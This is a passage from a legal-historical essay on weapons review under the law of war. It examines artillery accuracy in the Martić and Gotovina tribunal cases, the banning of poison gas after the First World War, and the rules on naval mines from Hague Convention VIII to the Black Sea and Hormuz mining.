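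Martić's lawyers argued on appeal that the Orkan was precise even at maximum range, citing a UN military observers' memorandum that gave a typical dispersion ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The ICTY appeals chamber (2008) replied that nobody had explained how the observers calculated those figures, whereas the prosecution's expert had worked from the rocket's firing tables and described his method in court. The judges added that even the observers' smaller ellipse would hardly make the trial chamber's finding unreasonable. This is doubtful on accuracy alone, because an ellipse of that size would fit inside the ministry's grounds. The spread of the bomblets supports the judges' conclusion better, because a rocket that burst over the edge of the complex would still have scattered them over the neighbouring streets.

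The defence also pointed out that the only other rocket available to the Serb forces, the Luna, was more powerful. The appeal judges considered this irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. They upheld the finding, but only "in the circumstances of the case", which is narrower than the trial chamber's description of the Orkan as an indiscriminate weapon. The prosecution's own expert had testified that armies use the Orkan mainly against soldiers and armoured vehicles and that it is not meant for populated areas. The case is therefore much stronger authority against firing the Orkan into a city from 50 km away than for banning it altogether.

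### Gotovina: the 200-metre standard

Three months later, Croatia attacked most of what was left of the breakaway republic. On 2 August 1995, the Croatian general Ante Gotovina ordered his units to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". The trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves. They measured how far each impact lay from the nearest target they considered legitimate. They accepted every impact within 200 metres as a shot at that target and treated every one farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

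Three witnesses had given evidence about accuracy, and none had suggested 200 metres. The judgment of the ICTY (2012) on appeal sets out their figures:

- A Dutch artillery expert described a 155-mm shell fired from 14.5 km. Causes internal to the gun and shell could shift its impact by up to 55 metres in range, and outside factors such as wind and air temperature could add 18 to 60 metres each.
- Gotovina's artillery chief gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in distance for the 130-mm guns that his forces had used, at 26 km.
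- A UN officer with artillery experience said that landing within 400 metres with the first shot would be acceptable.

According to the ICTY's courtroom summary, the appeal judges held unanimously that the trial chamber had erred in deriving its standard. The trial chamber had rejected the 400-metre figure partly because the UN officer might not have accounted for wind and similar factors, but it had not accounted for them itself. It had also applied the same 200-metre standard to guns firing from 19 km, guns firing from 27 km, and rocket launchers that two witnesses considered less accurate than the guns. For Obrovac, it had not established which weapons fired or from where. The prosecution defended 200 metres as a generous upper limit that favoured Gotovina, but the trial judges had never justified it that way.

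The appeal judges disagreed about what followed from the error. The majority found that, without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, and that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving military vehicles. They therefore reversed the finding that the attacks were unlawful, along with Gotovina's conviction, which depended on it. Judges Agius and Pocar dissented. Agius argued that the majority had assessed the remaining evidence piece by piece instead of as a whole. That evidence included the order itself, seven witnesses who described indiscriminate shelling in Knin, and Gotovina's remark at a planning meeting that his forces could destroy the town "in a few hours".

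The formula helps to show that the 200-metre line could prove little. Townley reports that only 4.5% of the attacks were unlawful by the trial chamber's measure. Even if every shell had been properly aimed, about 4.5% would have landed more than 200 metres from their targets if the guns had a CEP of 95 metres. That CEP is illustrative, but not far from the witnesses' figures.

The prosecution's stronger evidence was the shells that it said had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. Guns with a CEP of 95 metres would almost never miss by that much, and with a CEP of 200 metres only about one shell in 5,000 would. But with a CEP of 400 metres, about one in eight would. The judges could not tell ordinary scatter from deliberate fire at the town without knowing which CEP was correct.

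Inaccuracy therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. Martić's lawyers needed the Orkan to be precise, because an imprecise weapon was unlawful in a city, while Gotovina's lawyers benefited from a wide margin of error, because shells that landed far from a military target could then be explained as misses. If a gun regularly misses by 400 metres, the gunner may be cleared of aiming at houses, but there is still the question of whether anyone should have fired it into a town. The appeal judges said in a footnote that they were taking no position on whether using weapons with particular margins of error would be lawful in particular contexts.

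### Would a fixed number be better?

Nobody has settled the question since. In 2015 the ICRC asked for clarification of how accurate a weapon must be under the ban on indiscriminate attacks. In a 2020 paper it warned that unguided artillery, mortars and multiple rocket launchers are difficult to direct at a specific objective in populated areas, but it set no threshold.

The argument for a numerical limit on inaccuracy is that outside investigators, who seldom see an army's targeting data, could apply it using the locations of the craters. Within a ministry, a general who wants a weapon despite its inaccuracy would also find a number harder to dispute than "accurate enough in the circumstances". Townley thinks that public demand for clear judgments is growing, and warns that if governments do not offer clearer rules, campaigners may press for bans on whole classes of weapons, including some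 with legitimate uses.

After the Gotovina trial judgment, a group of military lawyers had the opposite worry: they feared that courts would infer a commander's guilt almost entirely from where shells had landed, without knowing what the commander knew or intended. A single accuracy limit would also be wrong for many targets. A maximum circular error probable (CEP) of 200 metres would forbid a rocket with a CEP of 1 km from attacking an isolated naval port, which it would usually hit, and allow a gun to fire at a 30-metre building in a crowded street, which it would miss 98 times in 100. States have written numerical failure rates for munitions into treaties, but a failure rate does not depend on the size of the target, whereas a CEP means little unless that size is known.

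One compromise would be to limit the ratio of the CEP to the target's radius, instead of the CEP itself. Requiring a CEP no larger than the radius, for instance, would mean that at least half the shots hit. This adjusts for the size of the target, but the V-1 would pass easily if London counted as the target, so the lawyer must first identify a single lawful objective. The ratio also doesn't account for where the misses land, which may be in the sea if the target is a port, or on a housing estate if it is a barracks.

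### What a reviewer can use

Both cases show what evidence a reviewer should demand, though neither sets a maximum CEP. Martić shows that the reviewer has to judge a weapon's accuracy at the range from which the army expects to fire it. A manufacturer's figure from a short test range would have been little guide to the Orkan's accuracy at 50 km. The reviewer should also ask what share of shots a quoted dispersion figure covers, and how the testers treated bias and failed launches. Gotovina shows that any limit the reviewer sets may not survive a challenge unless it is derived in writing from test data for each weapon and range.

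The reviewer can then compare the scatter with the smallest target on the army's list and with what surrounds it. The reviewer would probably approve the Orkan with conditions. The army could fire it at troops and armour in open country, but not into towns, and would have to fire from well inside its maximum range wherever civilians lived near the target. If the army refused those conditions because it wanted to attack cities with the rocket, the reviewer should reject the weapon, since the evidence from Zagreb would then apply to its expected use.

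## Deciding whether effects can be limited: gas clouds

A reviewer can judge a rocket mainly by where it lands, because it does its harm where it bursts. But gas keeps moving after it arrives, so an army can release it at the right place and time and still poison people it never meant to attack. This is why Article 51(4)(c) deals with a weapon's effects separately from its aim.

During the First World War, armies learned how hard gas was to contain, and in 1925, ten years after the first large attack, states agreed to ban its use. Whether this is a precedent for banning weapons whose effects nobody can limit depends on why states banned gas, and the evidence on that is mixed.

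### Waiting for the wind at Ypres

In the spring of 1915 the German army installed cylinders of chlorine, which damages the lungs, in its front trenches near the Belgian town of Ypres. It planned to open them when the wind blew towards the Allied lines. The wind on the Western Front usually blew from the west, towards the Germans, and Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would benefit more from gas than Germany once they used it too.

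The troops waited two weeks for a suitable wind, according to Jones in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. The wind either failed to come or changed just before the attack. They moved the cylinders from the south of Ypres to the north and had to postpone twice more. Meanwhile, Allied shells hit some of the cylinders, and the escaping gas killed three German soldiers and injured 50. Because of the delays, the attack also lost its reserves, which the army sent to Russia, as EBSCO recounts. By the end, the order was to release the gas when the wind was "half-way favourable". On 22 April the assault troops stood packed in their trenches from the morning until about five in the afternoon, when the wind turned.

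The cloud caused mass panic. The Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and captured ground that they held for two and a half years, but they had no reserves to push further, and their infantry was reluctant to walk into the gas. Later clouds that spring achieved less, partly because the defenders had improvised masks.

The Germans had more control over their gas than a Fu-Go crew had over its balloons. They could see the trenches they were attacking and wait for a suitable wind. But once they opened the valves, they could not stop the cloud at the second line of trenches, and it went on to whoever was living or working downwind.

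### The argument about cylinders

Germany was a party to the 1899 gas declaration, which commits its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). German officials argued that a gas cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile. That is a correct reading of the declaration's wording, although World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* calls the argument disingenuous.

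The words "sole object" left another gap. In 1899 the Russian delegate, Captain Scheine, originally proposed banning shells that spread harmful gas. An Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that all explosives give off some harmful gas, so Scheine narrowed the ban to shells made for that purpose. German lawyers later argued that it did not cover a gas shell that also threw out fragments. The declaration also ceased to apply to a war once a non-party joined it. The United States had refused to sign, so the declaration stopped applying to the First World War at the latest when the United States entered in April 1917.

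The same conference's regulations for land warfare were a bigger obstacle to the German case, because they banned "poison or poisoned arms" however an army delivered them. In *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), the legal historian Miloš Vec found that lawyers before 1915 had mostly taken this to mean poisoned wells, food and weapons. The French jurist Frantz Despagnet was unusual in comparing poisoned air to poisoned water. After the war, German jurists argued that gas was not poison, that France had broken the rules first and that an emergency excused Germany anyway. These defences fit together poorly, since a state that pleads reprisal concedes that a rule existed. Vec reports that modern scholars firmly reject the reprisal claim.

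The Allies made surprisingly little use of the law. The British commander Sir John French accused Germany of breaking its Hague commitments, but Vec found few official protests and none from France. In February 1918 the ICRC appealed to all sides to stop using gas, and the Allies replied that their own use was a reprisal. By then every major army on the Western Front was using gas, though its government had implicitly admitted that the weapon was illegal.

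### Loos

Britain first used gas on 25 September 1915, when its army attacked at Loos in northern France as part of a wider Allied offensive. Douglas Haig, a senior British commander, had doubts about the place and timing. After watching a successful gas trial, he decided the attack could succeed with gas and should not go ahead without it. But the French wanted the offensive and had already postponed it several times, so the British could not wait for suitable weather. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the gas companies, wrote in his diary that the nearly still air was "very unfavourable for a gas attack but the battle could not be postponed".

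On the right of the British line, the cloud helped two divisions advance. Elsewhere it moved too slowly, changed direction or lingered around the British trenches, and faulty connections leaked more gas among the men. In three days, Britain's own gas caused 2,639 British casualties and seven deaths. The National Army Museum also gives around 2,600 casualties and says very few died. These casualties were less than a twentieth of Britain's losses in the battle, most of which were unrelated to gas.

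The Germans limited the danger to themselves at Ypres by waiting for a favourable wind. At Loos, the British knew the wind was wrong but released the gas anyway, because they had built the attack around it and could not move the date. A reviewer who approves a weapon only for suitable weather should therefore ask whether the commander will be free to call off the attack. If the battle plan depends on the weapon, the commander will probably use it even in unsuitable weather.

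### From clouds to shells

Armies responded by putting gas into artillery shells. Gunners could choose a target beyond their own trenches and no longer needed the wind to carry the gas there. By the end of the war artillery had delivered some 85% of the poison gas used. Cloud attacks continued, and Britain, which usually had the wind behind it, launched 150 of the war's 220.

Shells could deliver gas to a target but could not keep it there. In July 1917 Germany introduced two new chemical weapons. One failed, and the other, mustard gas, was a spectacular success. Jones (2014), in *Yellow Cross*, takes this as evidence of the "impossibility of predicting how they would behave in the field".

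Mustard gas also made it harder to limit how long the effects lasted. It lingers on the ground and burns skin through clothing, so it can injure people who arrive long after the shelling. Doctors and nurses had to learn to treat patients without being poisoned themselves. In 1918 the retreating Germans used it to make ground impassable to their pursuers, but the contamination was just as dangerous to a farmer coming home. Legion Magazine's *Warfare Most Foul* quotes the Canadian private John Lynch, who wrote that a man who fired it released a force "free to bite friend or foe".

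Gas also reached civilians. In July 1917 mustard gas shells fell on Armentières, a French town just behind the British line where many residents had stayed, and dozens of them died. In March 1918 German gas shelling reached villages nearly 13 kilometres behind the front. British medical stations admitted 160,970 gas casualties between July 1917 and November 1918, of whom 1,859, or about 1.2%, died. There is no comparable count for civilians, so nobody can say how the harm to them compared with the harm to soldiers. The military death rate is a poor guide to the civilian one because soldiers had respirators and gas training.

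If the only objection to gas were that it spreads, clause (c) would not forbid every gas shell. A shell fired at troops in empty country might harm no civilians, while the same shell fired at a trench with a village downwind might harm many. The reviewer would have to ask who lives within reach of the drift, how long the ground stays dangerous and whether the gunners can know either before they fire. On the Western Front, armies fought for years among farms and towns, so normal use included firing gas where civilians lived downwind. The looser test in the American Law of War Manual might still permit such a shell, because some of its expected uses would be lawful. A ban on gas as such makes this assessment unnecessary.

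### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The peace treaties of 1919 treated gas as already illegal. The Treaty of Versailles described its use as "being prohibited" and on that basis forbade Germany to make or import it. The victors did not accept the same restriction for themselves. In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed in Washington to give up gas in war, but their treaty never came into force.

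The lasting ban on the use of gas came out of a conference that met in Geneva in May 1925 to regulate the arms trade. The first proposals covered only conventional weapons, according to The Trench, a website on chemical disarmament. An American delegate, Senator Theodore Burton, raised the question of gas. Restricting the trade in it proved difficult because peaceful industry needs many of the same chemicals. The delegates also had no legal basis for regulating its production, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, because no treaty outlawing the use of gas was in force. They settled for a separate protocol banning use.

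The Geneva Protocol closed the gaps in the 1899 declaration. It covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all similar liquids, materials and devices, so it applies whether the gas comes from a shell or a cylinder, and even if the weapon has a second purpose. It also bans "bacteriological methods of warfare", which no army had yet used on a large scale.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol had large gaps. States could still make and store gas, and the ban on using it applied only between parties. Many states joined with reservations that freed them from the ban if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke it first, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975.

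Two later treaties went further. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The case against them under clause (c) is even stronger than the case against gas, because a contagious disease can spread from person to person long after a gas cloud would have dispersed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, bans the use and possession of chemical weapons, requires states to destroy their stocks and allows no reservations to its articles. A party may not use gas even in retaliation. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check compliance, whereas the biological convention has no inspectorate. More than 190 states have joined the chemical convention.

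Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* points out that states have broken the ban repeatedly, though never on the scale of 1914–1918. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Swissinfo's *A century of chemical warfare* covers Halabja in Iraq and the alleged attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, which killed at least 70 people. Syria and Russia denied responsibility for it. In February 2025 the OPCW reported finding CS, a tear gas, in samples from near the front line in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use CS but bans its use as a method of warfare.

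### Was it banned because nobody could control it?

As early as 1899, supporters of the ban on gas shells argued that firing them at a besieged town would kill more non-combatants than ordinary shells would. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, opposed the ban. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* records that he thought it illogical to worry about suffocating men with gas when everyone accepted sinking an ironclad at midnight and drowning hundreds of sailors. He did not convince Andrew White, the head of the American delegation, who wrote in his diary that torpedoes hit only naval forces, whereas gas bombs might kill great numbers of women and children in towns.

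The same fear came up in Washington in 1922, now that aircraft could drop gas on cities. A later campaign text published by Alexander Street quotes a committee under the American general John Pershing, which called gas "abhorrent to civilization" and "fraught with the greatest danger to non-combatants". The text attributes this to experts from five powers. But one newspaper at the time reported that the British, French and American members condemned gas, while another reported that they favoured it. It is therefore uncertain how many specialists believed gas was uncontrollable, but politicians plainly heard the argument.

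The scope of the treaties is evidence against the explanation that states banned gas because it drifts. In 1899 they banned gas shells, the form that gunners could direct best, but not gas clouds, probably because nobody had thought of them. If drift had been the decisive problem in 1925, states could have banned clouds, or gas near towns, and still allowed shells on the battlefield. Instead, their ban also covered gas used against soldiers in an empty desert. The 1922 gas article and the 1925 protocol justify the ban only on the ground that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had "justly condemned" gas. Neither mentions civilians or drift.

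### Was it banned because it was cruel?

The wording of the 1899 gas declaration fits a concern about cruelty better than one about indiscriminate effects. The declaration says it was inspired by the 1868 Declaration of St Petersburg, in which states renounced small explosive bullets because they aggravated the suffering of men already out of action. A Red Cross introduction, reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, treats the gas declaration as an application of two older rules, against poison and against unnecessary suffering, neither of which concerns aim or spread.

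Public anger in 1915 was mostly about Germany breaking its word and about gas causing worse and longer pain than ordinary wounds. Literary Digest's *Moral Aspects of Asphyxiation* (1915) reported nearly universal condemnation on these grounds in the Allied countries six weeks after Ypres, though the cartoons printed with the article showed gas killing indiscriminately. Many officers also disliked gas, and Vec describes a widespread military view of poison as unmanly and unchivalrous.

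It is harder to show that gas was crueller than the alternatives. Fritz Haber, the chemist who planned Germany's gas war, argued that some gases killed more gently than shells, and most British gas casualties survived. Mahan had made a similar point before anyone had a working gas shell, noting that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. But states did not need to measure the suffering, because they already had a rule against poison, and after 1915 most people thought gas fell under it.

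### Was it banned because it brought little advantage?

On this view, governments gave up gas because they lost little by doing so, much as Royse says they gave up the free balloon. That was nearly true in 1899, when states did not yet have gas shells. Scheine proposed the gas ban only after his plan to ban new explosives had run into opposition, and Mahan's first objection was that no such shell was yet in practical use.

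The effects of gas were known by 1925, but historians disagree about how much it had achieved. Britain's official history concluded in 1947 that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose", and the historian L. F. Haber, Fritz Haber's son, judged it a failure. But armies used more of it every year, which suggests that their generals did not consider it useless. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of Germany's artillery ammunition and a quarter of Britain's, and all the main armies planned to use more in 1919. Gas never broke the stalemate, but it forced men to fight for hours in masks.

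This explanation is stronger for the Second World War, when the main powers in Europe had gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked the British chiefs of staff to study gas attacks on Germany, and dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion, like the length of skirts. According to Ulf Schmidt, in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, the chiefs outlined attacks on as many as sixty German cities but advised against using gas, because Germany would retaliate against London, and gas in France could slow the Allied advance and turn the French against the Allies. The Geneva Protocol hardly figured in the decision. The chiefs' reasons explain why Britain kept to the ban in 1944, but they don't explain why states had adopted it in 1925.

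### What gas is a precedent for

Revulsion against poison best explains the ban's scope, since it alone accounts for a rule that covers both shells and clouds and protects soldiers as well as civilians. The danger to civilians added to the revulsion, especially once bombers could reach cities. The limited advantage of using gas probably made governments more willing to sign, and fear of retaliation helped make them comply.

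Gas is weak support for the claim that states ban a weapon once they see that nobody can limit its effects. They saw this at Loos and went on using gas for three more years. A diplomat who wants to ban an autonomous weapon because its behaviour is unpredictable can cite gas to show that states can give up a weapon they have used on a large scale, and that they do better to define it by what it does than by how an army delivers it. But gas already fell under an old, widely understood prohibition that does not cover an autonomous weapon firing ordinary bullets. The diplomat would have to show that unpredictability alone justifies a ban, a question the states that banned gas never had to decide.

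## Limiting a weapon that stays active without its user: naval mines

An old rule against poison covered gas but not naval mines, which contained ordinary explosive. Critics objected to mines because nobody was present to choose which ship they sank. A mine can also stay active for years after it is laid, longer than any gas cloud lasts. In 1907 states tried to agree on restrictions that would make mines tolerable.

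Contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, were first used on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The two navies laid thousands, and both lost warships to them. The historian Richard Dunley, in *Mines*, recounts that the mines also sank neutral merchant ships. Some broke their moorings and drifted down the coast of neutral China, among fishing and trading boats. At the second Hague peace conference, in 1907, the Chinese delegation said that the mines had so far killed between five and six hundred Chinese civilians.

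### The bargain at The Hague

Public anger in Britain and the United States had led people to expect a ban, or at least strict limits. Britain proposed a ban, though accounts differ on how broad it was. Dunley describes a ban on all mines. *Naval mines* (2017), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, quotes a narrower version that would have outlawed contact mines only in the open sea, outside the belligerents' territorial waters. Either version suited Britain, which had the largest navy and did not want a cheap weapon to threaten it.

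Germany opposed the ban, as expected. Dunley blames the United States more, because its government decided, despite the outcry at home, that the military value of mines outweighed the humanitarian objection. Emerging naval powers wanted mines to slow pursuers and blockade ports, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a legal experts' workshop. These powers had reason to distrust a humanitarian proposal that would also have protected the British fleet. The compromise was Hague Convention VIII, which is still the only treaty specifically on naval mines.

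### The rules and their gaps

Article 1 of the convention requires self-neutralisation, which makes a weapon harmless after a set time or once its user loses control of it. An unanchored mine must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it stops controlling it. Chatham House explains that the one-hour limit gives a fleeing warship time to escape its pursuers but protects ships that pass later. In a steady two-knot current, a mine drifts 3.7 kilometres in an hour and would drift nearly 2,700 kilometres in a month.

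The convention does not define control, however. A captain who stays within sight of his drifting mines can claim that he still controls them and that the hour begins only when he leaves, even if he could not stop one from hitting a ferry.

An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. This rule directly addresses China's complaint, but it allows a mine that stays on its mooring to remain active indefinitely. Article 6 weakens the rule further by letting states whose mines lacked the necessary mechanism keep using them, provided they promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Article 1 also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. Nasu and Letts (2020) explain in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* that, in practice, a torpedo has to sink or otherwise become safe at the end of its run.

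Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The words "sole object" create the same gap as in the gas declaration of 1899, because a navy can nearly always say it also hoped to sink a warship. The article also does not cover the open sea.

Article 3 requires "every possible precaution" for the safety of peaceful shipping when a belligerent uses anchored mines. Belligerents must do their utmost to make the mines harmless "within a limited time", but the article doesn't say how long that is. They have to announce the danger zones only if they stop watching the mines, and then only "as soon as military exigencies permit", which the navy that laid the mines decides for itself.

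A hypothetical example shows how much a warning can change the chance that a mine hits a warship. Suppose two in every hundred ships crossing a minefield are enemy warships, and each mine explodes under the first ship to touch it. Without a warning, the chance that a mine hits a warship is 2%. If a published warning keeps away 99% of the merchant ships but none of the warships, about one merchant ship crosses for every two warships, and the chance rises to 67%. Unlike a Fu-Go crew, a minelayer can improve the odds by warning other ships to keep out. But the enemy also hears the warning, which gives navies a reason to use the exception for military exigencies.

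Neutral states that mine their own coasts have a stricter duty under Article 4. They must tell shipowners in advance where the mines are, with no exception for military needs.

Under Article 5, when the war ends, each state must do its utmost to remove its mines and must tell its former enemy the position of anchored mines it laid off that enemy's coast. But no article requires a navy to record the positions when it lays the mines, and a navy that kept no records has no positions to report. A long ceasefire also delays these duties, because the war has not formally ended.

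The largest gap is in Article 7, under which the convention applies only between its parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties". The balloon and gas declarations had the same gap.

### Why the rules failed in 1914

According to Dunley, Germany used mines with little regard for neutrals from the start of the First World War. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called mines "a hellish device", but within weeks his cabinet was discussing how to use them specifically against neutral ships. By October he had ordered minelaying "on a Napoleonic scale".

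Dunley's explanation is that mines were cheap and effective, and that a state could plausibly deny having laid them. Each navy also expected the others to use mines, so it built and planned to use its own. Dunley concludes that moral agreement is not enough for arms control. States must also lose more than they gain by using the weapon, and they must be able to see whether others are complying.

A later case supports the point about deniability. In 1988 a mine broke the keel of the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Persian Gulf. Just Security attributes the mine to Iran, as the US government did at the time. But in 2003 the International Court of Justice called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

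The convention's text also helps explain the failure. Russia had never joined, so under Article 7 the convention did not formally apply when the war broke out. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed both sides to lay moored mines in the open sea. Because no strict rule bound the navies in 1914, the events of that year are poor evidence that navies will break one. They do support Dunley's more general argument, because the states that wanted to keep mines also kept the rules weak.

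### Whether the convention became customary law

According to the Chatham House summary, the convention has since become customary law and so binds every state. If that is right, Article 7 no longer matters. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, doubts that the answer is so simple. Only 28 states ratified the convention, and several major coastal states, including Russia, Spain and Portugal, never joined. Supporters of the customary view have not explained how a treaty that expressly applies only to its parties came to bind everyone else. The International Court has considered the convention at least twice without declaring it customary law.

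Plotnikov himself concludes that the convention reflects older customary principles, above all distinction and the duty to take precautions. The duty to take precautions binds every navy on either view, but a state that is not party to the convention could dispute the specific one-hour limit.

Military manuals are the best evidence for the broader view. The British, American, French, Canadian and Australian manuals all draw on the convention, directly or through later restatements. So do Ukrainian military instructions of 2004 and 2017, although there is no record that Ukraine ratified it. Manuals are evidence only of what states accept as law, and there is much less evidence that navies have followed these rules. The convention did little to restrain anyone in 1914, but later lawyers have been able to cite it, and states have not agreed on a better text.

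### Corfu Channel and Nicaragua

In its two main rulings on mines, the International Court held states responsible for failing to warn of them. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, Saumarez and Volage, struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Corfu and the mainland. The explosions killed more than 40 sailors and damaged Saumarez beyond repair. Three weeks later British forces swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 moored contact mines.

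The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but they concluded in 1949 that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have warned shipping in general and the approaching British ships in particular. Because the two countries were at peace, the judges did not rely on the Hague convention. They based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". The court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, a debt Albania did not settle until the 1990s. The judges also held that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

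In early 1984, people working for the CIA laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports, while the United States was supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government. By Nicaragua's account, the explosions damaged or destroyed about a dozen vessels, killed two people and wounded 14. The United States issued no official warning to shipping.

The court ruled in 1986 that the minelaying was an unlawful use of force and violated Nicaragua's sovereignty. It found that failing to disclose the mines' existence and location was a separate breach of customary law. The judges linked this breach to the humanitarian principles underlying the Hague convention, which both countries had joined. The United States had withdrawn from the case and never paid compensation.

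Corfu Channel partly resolves Dunley's problem of deniability. Britain could prove that Albania had known about the mines and kept silent, even though it could not prove who had laid them. This kind of proof works mainly near a watched coast, because a mine found drifting in the open sea may give no indication of who knew about it.

### Influence mines

The convention mentions only automatic contact mines. Influence mines, which navies used widely from the Second World War onwards, explode without being touched when their sensors detect a passing ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. Many lie on the seabed, usually in water less than 200 metres deep, where they are hard to find and sweep. Designers can make them switch on and off by remote control or destroy themselves after a set time.

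A bottom mine has no mooring to break, so it is much less likely to drift into another country's waters. It can also let a fishing boat pass and explode only under a larger ship. But its sensors respond to a ship's physical characteristics, not its flag or cargo, so a mine set for a naval supply ship may also explode under a merchant tanker of similar size and engine noise.

According to Chatham House's summary, a mine capable of discrimination does not have to become harmless if it breaks loose, as long as its users program it to attack only legitimate targets. This exception relies heavily on the mine's sensor. A mine tested against the shipping in one channel may drift into another where the ships are quite different and nobody is there to notice.

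When the United States mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong in May 1972, newer technology allowed it to keep the mines inactive for three days so that foreign ships could leave. President Nixon announced the operation publicly, and the US Navy cleared the remaining mines after the peace agreement of 1973. The United States thus met the convention's requirements on notice and removal, although the convention's wording does not cover the mines it used.

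Technology has also made it less clear what counts as a mine. An unmanned craft that waits off a port and then rams a ship might legally be a mine, a torpedo or a warship. Nasu and Letts present the case for each classification but do not choose one. If states treat the craft as a warship, the rules on self-neutralisation do not apply to it.

### What the San Remo Manual adds

States have since banned many landmines but have not agreed on a new treaty for mines at sea. Sweden proposed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 framework treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, but found little support. Instead, legal and naval experts restated the law in the San Remo Manual of 1994, which is influential but does not bind states. Its rules apply to all naval mines, including influence mines.

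Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, summarises its basic principles on mines:

- A belligerent may lay mines only for a legitimate military purpose.
- It must keep some control over them, or be able to make them safe if it loses control.
- It must notify others of minefields.
- It must record where the mines are, so that somebody can clear them after the fighting.

The duty to record fills the gap in Article 5. The duty to notify is also stricter than in the convention, because it applies even while the navy is still watching the mines and whether or not military needs permit notice. The manual exempts mines that can explode only against military objectives from this duty, which gives a navy an incentive to overstate how well its sensors can distinguish ships.

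The manual also forbids mining neutral waters and laying mines that in practice prevent ships from passing between neutral waters and the open sea. It does not specify how to give notice. The later Newport Manual, another restatement by experts, accepts diplomatic channels, notices to mariners, public announcements or messages through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

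### Drifting mines in the Black Sea

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and closed the north-western Black Sea to commercial shipping the same day. On 3 March the Estonian cargo ship Helt sank near Odesa, reportedly after a drifting mine hit it. In September a mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper near Romania's coast, and in the autumn of 2023 suspected mines damaged at least three neutral merchant ships. Plotnikov, who lists these incidents, warns that outsiders often cannot tell whose mines they were.

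Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the drifting mines. Russia's security service said in March 2022 that hundreds of Ukrainian mines had broken loose near Ukrainian ports. Ukraine's foreign ministry replied that Russia was releasing mines as "uncontrolled drifting ammunition" to discredit Ukraine, and said that Russia had seized Ukrainian mines when it occupied Crimea in 2014. If Russia did seize them, finding a Ukrainian mine on a Romanian beach would not show who had laid it. In May the IMO warned ships about floating mines off Romania and Turkey without saying who was responsible.

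Neither country is clearly a party to the Hague convention, so the legal argument again depends on customary law. Colonel Leonid Zaliubovsky, a senior Ukrainian naval lawyer, says Ukraine laid only anchored mines, kept them out of neutral waters and notified Russia. The convention requires notice to shipowners and governments, so notifying Russia does not meet its standard. Ukraine warned shipping in February 2022 that its ports were closed, but never published the danger zones created by its own mines.

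Plotnikov finds strong grounds to believe that Ukraine has complied, and states that no Ukrainian mine has hit a commercial vessel in Ukrainian waters. That is hard to reconcile with the article's own account of how difficult the mines are to attribute. The incidents do suggest that some moored mines stayed active after they broke loose, which the convention was meant to prevent. In 2024 Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria, none of which was at war, agreed to clear mines together.

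### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *Mined and Blockaded*, an April article in Just Security, reports estimates that Iran had between 2,000 and 6,000 naval mines at the start of the war. It also cites US officials who said that Iranian crews had laid mines from small boats in the dark without mapping them, and that some of the mines had drifted.

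In June the IMO estimated that about 80 mines lay in the usual shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes*). Its head told a United Nations briefing that the evidence for mines there came from several governments and from a memorandum signed by Iran and the United States. Iran promised in the memorandum to clear them (Asharq Al-Awsat, *115 Vessels, 2,500 Seafarers Evacuated from Strait of Hormuz Since Tuesday*). Because the usual lanes were unsafe, the IMO evacuated 136 ships and 2,900 seafarers by two other routes.

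American divers and underwater drones did much of the clearing instead. In late August the US military announced that it had cleared the established lanes after months of work. At the same time, a maritime security centre warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*).

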